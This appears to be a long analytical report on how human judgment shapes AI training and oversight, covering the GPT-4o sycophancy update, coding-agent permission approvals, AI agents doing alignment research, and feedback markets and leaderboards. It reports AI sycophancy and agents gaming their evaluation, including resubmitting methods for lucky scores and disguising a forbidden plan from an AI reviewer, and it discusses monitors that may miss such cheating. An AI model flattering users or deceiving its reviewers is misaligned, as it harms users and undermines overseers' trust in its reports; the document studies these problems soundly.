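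| HealthBench (2025) | Physicians, through rubrics | Rubrics for 5,000 conversations | Evaluation | Applying the rubrics to each new answer |
| Claude Opus 4.8 experiment (2026) | An automated audit | Over 50 solutions tested | Alignment training of an early version | Designing the examples and judging the results |

### One rubric or a thousand comparisons

A thousand comparisons would have been at most 0.5% of the data used to train InstructGPT's reward model. The average contractor supplied about 5,000, even by the lowest estimate. In Constitutional AI, each of the 16 principles was used to decide about 11,400 comparisons. By this count, whoever wrote one principle had over ten times as much influence as a person who made a thousand comparisons.

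The count exaggerates each principle's influence, because many of the principles overlapped. When Bai and colleagues varied how many principles the model used to revise its answers, the harmlessness scores hardly changed, so removing one principle would probably have made little difference. Each HealthBench rubric covers only one of 5,000 conversations, so its author also has little effect on the total score, however many answers a machine grades with it.

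A standard has the most influence when it is general and nobody else has written a similar one. The instruction to Anthropic's crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer is an example. Whoever wrote it affected tens of thousands of judgments, and a crowdworker who thought evasive answers were unhelpful could do little about it. To compare the influence of standards and individual judgments properly, a developer would have to retrain a model once without one rubric and once without a thousand comparisons, then see which omission changed the model more.

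Mistakes also do more harm when the person making them has more influence. Other contributors will usually outvote one who picks the wrong answer, but a rubric that awards points for an outdated drug dose will do so every time it is used. The rubric's author can correct it only if somebody shows her the answers that scored well. She may also lose the job of writing it, since researchers are working on rubrics written by models, the subject of *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026).

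### Checking the grader against people

Before relying on AI feedback, Bai and colleagues tested how well models could judge 438 pairs of answers that the researchers had already ranked. The models were approaching the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and larger models did better, so it was reasonable to try the method.

When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model against the reward model for too long, it began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile requests. The reward model evidently scored these replies highly, but people who read them could see that something had gone wrong. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

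A developer therefore needs to compare the grader with people again after training, using the new model's answers. The 438 pairs and the Google DeepMind audit of a fact-checking model show that developers make such comparisons. Neither came with a published schedule for repeating the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how often developers do so.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has documented a case in which users' approval helped train a model badly. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

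OpenAI trained GPT-4o with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The users who pressed them were unpaid and had no instructions about what to judge. Someone who asks about a bad business plan may reward the model for praising it and later lose money.

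Adding a signal can change what a model learns. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 10 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs data give them 4 and 10. If the thumbs data count for 20%, the frank answer wins by 8.8 to 6.8. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 8 to 7. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, but its early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but they have not been proven to be its only cause.

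Before launch, the update generally did well in automated tests of the model's behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a small trial with real users. OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, did not name sycophancy as a problem, but several thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in tone. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good scores and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

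OpenAI began the launch on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The expert testers noticed a fault that the measurements missed, but their judgment did not change the release. The model did learn from users' feedback, but the buttons recorded only whether users liked an answer, not whether its advice was good for them. Paying users for the same feedback would not have fixed this.

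OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. These commitments address the right failure, and the best evidence that they work would be a later case in which testers' doubts stopped a launch despite good metrics.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

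An approval rate of 97% is consistent with careful review, because most of the requests were probably safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A careful user who refuses all ten, plus 20 harmless ones she doesn't need, approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but he will probably let through nine or ten of the dangerous ones. To tell these users apart, Anthropic needed to know how often people approve dangerous requests.

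Researchers hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

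The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, not far below the 97% of all commands that ordinary users approve. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. By then they were approving dangerous commands about as often as ordinary users approve commands in general, which is close to rubber-stamping. This decline is better evidence that repeated approvals wear down attention than the user complaints Mitchell and colleagues had to rely on. However, testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been quick to approve from the start, which would explain part of the decline.

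The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because none of their own files were at risk in the test environment. Anthropic also published the result in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in showing that people did badly. It was more cautious in an earlier post, where it reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that employees had refused or that somebody had later flagged. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

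People pay more attention when they have something substantial to decide. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. They may reject a good plan because they want something else, but people who reject that many are at least reading them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour across about 400,000 sessions, with users making about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

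Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

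That reading is plausible, but not every interruption is oversight. In a sample of 500,000, about 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares held for experienced users, they would interrupt to correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns. The figures don't measure how many errors went uncaught while nobody was watching. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying conversations.

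Mitchell and colleagues suggest other signs of fading attention, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that do not rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. They warn that employers could use such data to monitor workers' performance, and that people may change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the window open for a minute before clicking.

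These permission requests are safety checks made while people use the product. They affect training only if a developer treats an approved action as successful. In that case, the tester study suggests that the developer should give little weight to an approval that follows fifty others.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could do the work of researchers who fix a model's bad behaviour. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, social bias and giving in to requests meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

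For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, and a full run by five agents cost up to $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so one idea could cost $1,200.

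The people could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. The experiment shows that a search that uses few resources and has reliable scores can beat an expert's first suggestion, but not that the agents have better ideas than an expert who is allowed to experiment.

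A second comparison better shows whether people can usefully steer such a search. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. But in the benchmark-writing experiments at Weston's laboratory, detailed human direction improved the results. This may be because Chen's agents received a score after every attempt and could abandon a poor idea, whereas there is no ready-made score to guide the search for a good benchmark.

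People still made the decisions that defined success. They chose the ten failures, selected and validated the benchmarks, set the computing budget and banned shortcuts such as copying a stronger model's answers. They also decided how to combine the scores. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

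and took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by improving on the easy tests and ignoring another. This choice mattered, because methods tuned on only one benchmark did not carry over to new tests.

The researchers hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the leading methods beat the untrained model on all ten. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, which ruled out several of the best human ideas.

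AI models did most of the routine checking. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before training, and another compared the code with the agent's short paper describing the method. The papers were meant to let a person understand and verify the work, since the agents produced far more methods than anyone could rerun. After each run, an AI monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full.

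This process identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating the monitors found produced a winning method, but the count excludes anything they missed. The agents and their reviewers were the same model, which makes shared blind spots a particular risk.

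The agents need a benchmark for each failure they try to reduce, so Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a weakness of their method. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, one of the ten failures the agents reduced, in April 2025. Finding new failures is open-ended work, and people are still better at some work of that kind, such as choosing between research proposals in TASTE. Chen and colleagues hope to automate part of it too, by training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI is likely to have.

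## Market data on pay, demand and job continuity

AI developers publish little about what they spend on human judgment. Most available figures come from the companies that sell it, their investors, or journalists who have seen leaked accounts. These figures show steep growth, but very few show how long one person's work lasts.

### Rough estimates of total spending

The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (December 2025) put developers' spending on training data at over $10 billion for the year, most of it by about five companies. The article warned that no good statistics exist. Its figure came from investors and industry insiders, many of whom benefit if the market looks large.

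Adding up the sellers' revenues gives a smaller number, about $3.8 billion. The latest figures in the article were $2 billion for Scale AI (a 2025 forecast), just over $1 billion for Surge AI (for 2024), $500 million for Mercor, $150 million for Handshake and $100 million for Micro1, a smaller company. The rest would have to come from growth at Surge, dozens of other vendors and work that developers organise themselves, which is possible, but nobody has shown it.

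Other estimates vary widely. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, cites a value of $3.8 billion for the data-labeling market in 2024 and expects it to grow 28.4% a year. That would make it $4.9 billion in 2025, about half The Verge's figure, perhaps because "labeling" covers fewer kinds of work. AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026) reports a much higher estimate from a talk by Sean Cai, who works with companies on selling their data. He estimated that each laboratory spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Five laboratories would then spend $50 billion to $75 billion, and Mercor, one of the largest sellers, would receive only about 2% of that. Cai did not explain what the estimate includes, so it deserves little weight.

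A cautious estimate is that developers spent at least several billion dollars in 2025 and considerably more in 2026. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies* (2026), based on the company's financial documents, reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025.

These documents also show how misleading "annualized" revenue can be. A company usually calculates it by multiplying its latest month's revenue by twelve. Mercor announced annualized revenue of $500 million in September 2025, but its revenue for all of 2025 works out to about $360 million. In July 2026 it announced that the annualized figure had passed $2 billion in June, but its revenue for the first half of the year was equivalent to $1.2 billion a year. The announcements could both be true, because a fast-growing company's annualized revenue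 is always higher than the revenue in its accounts.

### What reaches Mercor's contractors

Mercor's gross revenue includes the money it passes on to contractors. These payments make up about two-thirds of the total, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), a summary of The Information's reporting.

Mercor said in October 2025 that it paid over $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors. In Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), *When you go from $2 million a month*, two Mercor engineers put the figure at over $2 million in May 2026. News reports in mid-2026 said it was over $4 million a day.

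| Date | Payout per day | Contractors | Average per contractor per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.5 million | 30,000 | $350 |
| May 2026 | $2 million | 30,000 | $467 |
| Mid-2026 | $4 million | 30,000 | $933 |

The last row is a little higher than the accounts suggest, since two-thirds of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day. If the rounded contractor counts are roughly right, Mercor has paid about the same number of people for more hours or at higher rates as it has grown.

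Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in September 2025 that its average rate was $95 an hour. At that rate, $933 a week pays for about ten hours of work, so either the typical contractor works part-time or many earn much less than $95 an hour. Both could be true, since the average may combine a surgeon who works two hours with a general rater who works forty.

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) describes "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. The 30,000 who were active in a typical week are 0.6% of five million. The larger number is how many people Mercor can call on for buyers, not how many jobs there are.

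Mercor also expects to keep a larger share of its revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. It has forecast 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. If contractors' pay remains nearly all of its direct costs, their share of each dollar of revenue would fall from about 67 cents to 44 by 2030. Revenue would have to grow by about half to keep their total pay at its current level. Mercor plans to grow faster than that, but it made these forecasts for potential investors.

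### Advertised rates in late 2026

*The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs compares the hourly rates that platforms advertised between November 7 and December 4, 2026. On the last day, 3,988 open roles had an advertised rate. The table shows the platforms with the highest and lowest median rates in four fields.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
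| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

Part of each gap exists because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. For red-teaming, the overall median is $90, with Mercor at $50 and AfterQuery at $150.

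The platform therefore seems to affect pay more than the profession does. The highest medians in the four fields differ by a factor of only 1.6. This makes an advertised rate a poor measure of what a person's judgment is worth to a developer.

Advertised pay is also a poor measure of income. An advertisement for $300 an hour counts the same whether the platform hires one person or a thousand, and it may lead to only a few hours of work. Job boards need applicants, and high rates attract them. The best-known rates are the highest ones, such as the $400 an hour for attorneys that PYMNTS took from a Bloomberg report. The same report gave $170 an hour for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

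### From general raters to specialists

Specialists earn the high rates, and developers have been moving towards using them. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS. Several companies cut general raters in the second half of 2025, though their reasons varied.

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Rival developers stopped trusting Scale as a neutral supplier and took work elsewhere. Handshake's chief executive said demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight. Scale then laid off hundreds of people. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* quotes an email to staff in which the company blamed "shifts in market demand" and admitted expanding too quickly. In October Scale also cut a team of contractors who did general work.

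In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI began shifting from general to specialist "AI tutors", who label and explain data for its chatbot Grok. On September 12, it told at least 500 general tutors that they were losing their jobs, according to Business Recorder's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). It planned to increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold. The same month, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated and improved Google's AI products.

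Demand for specialists has not been steady either. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that xAI paused hiring specialist tutors in June 2026, less than nine months after announcing the tenfold increase. The company gave no official reason, and the regulatory explanation in the headline is a guess. *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company was recruiting a few days later, so the pause was not total.

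Mercor's largest known cut came on November 11, 2025, when it told contractors that a Meta project called Musen was ending because of "project scope changes". More than 5,000 people had worked on Musen at its peak, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, and several had recently heard that it would continue until the end of the year. Mercor soon offered them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. One person who moved said the tasks were the same.

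The pay cut was

(21 − 16) / 21 = 23.8%

A contractor who worked 40 hours a week on Musen earned $840. On Nova, the same hours paid $640, and she would have had to work 52.5 hours a week to earn $840. Mercor told contractors that Nova would offer steadier work and higher limits on hours, so some may have recovered part of the loss by working more.

A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not tell Business Insider which details were wrong. Foody said the company had always described the work as temporary (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*).

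If the contractors' account is right, Musen ended because the buyer could get the same judgments for less, not because the AI had learned the skill or Meta wanted specialists. This fits the low elasticities that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues cited for online work, where a pay cut drives away few people. It is unclear whether Meta or Mercor kept the $5.

### A few large buyers

Mercor earned $559 million, about 91% of its revenue, in the first half of 2026 from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. All its other customers brought in $55 million. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

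Losing a customer can be serious. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of a data breach in the spring. Meta's work was still on hold in July. Mercor still grew quickly because other laboratories were buying more, but people on Meta projects could not necessarily move to the new projects, which may have needed different skills.

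The Australian company Appen did not recover from a similar loss of business. Five clients, Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon, supplied 80% of its revenue. Its market value fell 97%, from over $4.3 billion in August 2020 to under $130 million by late 2025, while the industry boomed. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, notes that customers have cut their spending on data companies from time to time, and that Appen now increasingly serves Chinese developers. Mercor also plans to look for Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

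Large buyers also avoid depending on any one vendor. Cai says laboratories use 20 to 30 vendors because they doubt that a single vendor can supply more data without losing quality. A laboratory with that many vendors can drop one with little disruption. A vendor whose experts found a problem would therefore risk a large contract by telling the laboratory to delay a release.

Sellers of expert data say they will soon have a wider range of customers. Mercor forecasts that AI startups and large companies in other industries will bring it more revenue than model developers by 2028, and that developers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. In *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026), Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures says that more businesses will buy expert data as open models become good enough to build on. Sapphire had just invested in Mercor at that valuation, so Das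 has a strong financial interest in the forecast. More buyers would make contributors less dependent on any one laboratory, but an accountant whom a bank pays to test its AI agent would still have no influence over the underlying model.

### How a project runs out

Longreads, introducing The Verge's reporting on data workers, predicts that "any particular gig" will last only until machines can do the task. If training raises a model's success rate on a batch of accounting problems from 20% to 98%, another batch of the same difficulty would teach it very little, since almost every attempt would succeed. The developer can stop buying accounting problems or ask for harder ones, which fewer accountants can write. A junior accountant's project may then end even as spending on accounting rises.

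Cai describes the same effect for sellers, whose datasets lose value as models improve. But a project can also end because the budget ran out, the data were poor or the developer changed its plans. Companies usually give contractors reasons as vague as "project scope changes", so outsiders can't tell how often a project ends because the model has learned the skill.

Automatic checks can replace many hours of human grading with fewer hours of better-paid engineering. Suppose a developer has 1,000 programming problems and wants to grade 100 attempts at each. At five minutes per attempt, human graders would need about 8,300 hours, which would cost $500,000 at $60 an hour. If engineers instead spent two hours writing tests for each problem, they would need 2,000 hours, which would cost $240,000 at $120 an hour. If the developer later wanted 1,000 attempts at each problem, the tests would cost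 no more, while human grading would cost $5 million.

Demand can still be highest in fields where such checks are possible. Vendors told The Verge that developers most want work in fields that are both valuable and fairly easy to verify. They ranked software engineering first, followed by finance and consulting. Law is popular but harder to check. A working check makes a good task more useful because a model can practise on it thousands of times.

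Current rates do not measure how pay changes after a check is introduced. The top advertised rate is $120 for software engineers and $400 for attorneys, but attorneys often charge more for their ordinary work too. Measuring the effect would require tracking the rate for one kind of task from before the check existed until well after.

### Lasting demand or one-time purchases

Rising spending could mean that developers have a lasting need for human judgment, or that they are buying one skill after another and never returning to the earlier ones. The theory that experts put themselves out of work by codifying their knowledge predicts something close to the second pattern.

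Total spending can't distinguish between these explanations, because a long series of one-time purchases can look like steady growth. Foody points out that the United States has more than 800 occupations. If developers could capture each one with a single $50 million purchase, the market would look healthy until they had spent $40 billion, which is four years of spending at The Verge's estimate for 2025.

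Some evidence suggests that demand will last. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told The Verge that laboratories still buy the old types of data alongside the new ones. People in the industry said that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for each training run. At ten hours a rubric and $95 an hour, 100,000 rubrics would cost $95 million per run. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argues that a model with truly general abilities would need less human data as it improved, but laboratories are spending more than ever. He expects companies to keep buying data as their ways of working change.

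Kang's argument is the most useful of these because Kang does not appear to be selling data. It is good evidence that, by late 2025, models did not generalise well enough to make experts unnecessary. It doesn't show that developers use the same experts again, or even experts with the same skills.

Other data purchases look like one-offs. The mattress company Eight Sleep wanted its beds to detect snoring, so a data company had more than 50,000 people label snores. Once the beds could recognise a snore, there would be little reason to ask those people again. The cuts to general raters also suggest that developers can lose interest in a whole category of work, although sometimes, as with Musen, they just want it at a lower price.

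Individual workers' accounts differ on how long the work lasts. Futurism relays a Wall Street Journal interview with a video editor who had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months. Katya's project was paused after two days. Nobody has published figures showing which is more typical.

Repeat purchases would be a better measure than total spending:

repeat rate = this year's spending on skills bought last year / last year's spending on those skills

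Suppose a developer spends $100 million on ten skills in one year and $200 million in total the next. If $150 million of the second year's money goes to the same ten skills, the repeat rate is 150% and demand for them is growing. If only $20 million goes to them, the rate is 20% and the growth comes from spending on other skills. Each skill has to be defined narrowly, because a category like "accounting" could hide a complete change in the work, from checking sums to judging whether a company's forecasts are honest.

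The same dataset would have to include contributors' records, because lasting demand for a skill does not guarantee lasting work for the person who has it.

| | Same people return | Different people do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Developer buys the same skill again | Steady jobs | Steady demand, but replaceable workers |
| Developer buys a new skill | People teach one skill after another | One-time purchases |

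Researchers could estimate how common each case is by taking everyone paid in January and recording who was still being paid in July, how many hours they worked, on what kind of task and at what rate. The rate is essential because work on Musen and Nova would otherwise count as continuous employment. Researchers should also separate people who left from those whose project closed.

For oversight, the most important distinction is between paying people to make training material and paying them to examine finished models, but published spending figures combine the two. A developer that needs human judgment to decide whether each new version is acceptable has to pay for it again with every release, while one that needs only rubrics and practice tasks can stop buying them once the model has learned from them.

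Mercor probably already has much of this information. Brazeal and Shimozawa describe a system that links payments to projects and contracts, and a new ledger that will permanently record each payment. Mercor could publish monthly counts of returning contractors, grouped by type of work and hourly rate, without naming contractors or clients.

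## Case studies of open feedback platforms and public panels

Mercor and its competitors decide whom to hire for each project. A few organisations have instead let anyone judge AI output, or have asked a panel of ordinary people how AI should behave. Some paid participants, while others relied on volunteers. Only some can name a model that changed as a result.

### Yupp

Yupp paid the public to compare AI answers. It launched on June 13, 2025 with $33 million from investors led by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025), a user typed a request, saw answers from two or more of the platform's 500-plus models, and said which was best and why. Yupp used these choices to rank the models on a public leaderboard and sold the data to AI developers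 for training and evaluation.

Users spent credits to send requests and earned them by giving feedback, with better feedback earning more. SiliconANGLE reported at launch that users could exchange credits for cryptocurrency or ordinary money. Failory's *Paid to use AI*, a post-mortem of the company, dates the "Cash Out" feature to later in 2025 and says only some users had it.

a16z crypto's *Investing in Yupp* described each choice as a digitally signed packet of data. Buyers could trace where the data came from, users could audit their own contributions, and "no one can manipulate the rewards or results". But a signature only proves that a particular account submitted a preference and that nobody has altered it since. A user who clicks at random, or has a chatbot do the clicking, produces equally valid signatures.

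Yupp had to recognise better feedback in order to pay more for it, but its format made this difficult. Users wrote their own requests, so there was no answer key. Peer prediction requires a second person to judge the same answers, but normally only the person who wrote the request saw them. Yupp could have shown some answers to other users as a check, at extra cost. Neither its launch publicity nor the reports of its closure include figures on cheating, so it is unclear how large a problem cheating was.

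On March 31, 2026, less than ten months after its launch, founders Pankaj Gupta and Gilad Mishne announced that Yupp was closing. By then it offered 800 models and reported 1.3 million users, millions of preferences a month and a few AI laboratories as customers. techx24's *Yupp shuts down after raising $33M from a16z crypto’s Chris Dixon*, a copy of a TechCrunch report, quotes the founders as saying that Yupp "didn't reach a strong enough product-market fit", partly because AI had improved so much in the previous few months. Gupta added that the future was "not just models but agentic systems".

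The TechCrunch report gives a different reason: laboratories were paying for feedback from specialists such as PhDs. Mercor's rapid growth in the same months supports this, since it shows that buyers were spending plenty of money on human judgment elsewhere.

The two explanations are compatible. An ordinary user can compare two chatbot replies in a minute, but few users can compare two programs that an agent spent a day writing, and fewer would do it for credits. A shift from chatbots to agents would therefore lead developers to rely more on experts. Failory adds that users enjoy comparing answers at first, then mostly want one system that works.

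Price may also have mattered. For each comparison, Yupp had to pay for at least two model runs plus the credits it gave out, while Chatbot Arena collected similar comparisons from volunteers. If laboratories were still buying the older types of data, as Surge's founder said, Yupp may have been an expensive source of that data.

It isn't known whether Yupp's data changed any model. Its customers paid for the data, but developers do not use everything they buy.

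### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has collected votes from unpaid visitors since 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a single score for each model, whereas a reward model scores each answer. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it 64% of the time, and one rated 10 points higher should win just over 51% of the time. This method is fairer than counting wins because beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one. It assumes that the results used to calculate a score are a fair sample of the model's performance.

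Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Arena had broken this assumption by letting some developers test many unreleased versions under false names and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

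Submitting several versions of a model and keeping the best score gives a developer an advantage even if the versions are identical, because scores vary by chance. If a developer submits ten identical copies and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

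LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that developers can pick the version that scored highest by chance. LMArena's better argument is that new votes after a model's release gradually cancel out the luck. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero after that. An 11-point lead means fewer than two extra wins in every hundred comparisons.

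LMArena has the stronger case on how much luck matters. The much larger gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose how much the versions differed. The paper also reports the gains inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

Private testing also finds the version that Arena's voters like best, and collecting new votes does not remove this effect. LMArena considers it a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. But it is a benefit only to the extent that voters like good answers. Users' approval helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and a voter who sees two answers once has no more chance than those users did to discover that an answer gave bad advice.

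The two sides also disagreed about who gets the voters' data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. LMArena objected that the paper put open models' share at 8.8%, and said the real figure was 40.9%. Most of this difference comes from how "open" is defined. The paper attributes 8.9% to models whose makers publish everything needed to rebuild them and another 29.7% to models that people can only download, for a total of 38.6%.

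When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 questions graded by an AI, with no human votes. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps a model answer Arena-style questions, but not how much it would raise the model's score with real voters.

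LMArena promised to state that any developer may test several versions of a model, to mark retired models, and to label some scores "provisional". If a developer tests more than ten versions at once, the released model's score stays provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. These promises do not meet the critics' main demand, that LMArena permanently publish every score. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which enters its models in LMArena.

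The payment rules in incentive theory guard against cheating by contributors. The main problem Singh and colleagues found at Arena came from developers, so paying voters or checking their work would not have fixed it. Voters have some influence, because a developer with several candidates may release the one voters prefer. But voters don't know when this happens and can't ask for a different test.

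### Bittensor

Bittensor is the closest anyone has come to running something like Miller and Drexler's agoric systems on a large scale. It pays for AI work with newly created units of its own cryptocurrency, TAO. The network has 128 markets called subnets, each for one kind of work, such as generating text or predicting protein structures. In each subnet, "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Miners and validators each receive 41% of the subnet's new tokens, and its owner gets 18%. People take part mostly by supplying computers and software rather than by reading answers themselves.

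The network pays miners in tokens it creates, so they can earn a living even if no customer wants what they produce. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) values the new tokens at about $1.2 million a day, or roughly $450 million a year. *State of Bittensor*, a report by the trading firm FalconX, says several subnets now have annualized revenue above $1 million. Unless other subnets earn far more, investors in the token are paying for most of the work.

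Validators' scores count in proportion to their *stake*, the amount of the currency they or their backers have locked up. The network takes the stake-weighted median of the scores and cuts any higher score down to it. Suppose three validators hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The largest validator holds more than half of the stake, so the median is 0.2 and the other two scores are cut to that. The two smaller validators also earn less for disagreeing, even if the miner's work was excellent.

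*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examines nearly two years of records from 121,567 wallets (accounts that hold Bittensor's currency). In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake, so a small group could have controlled the scores.

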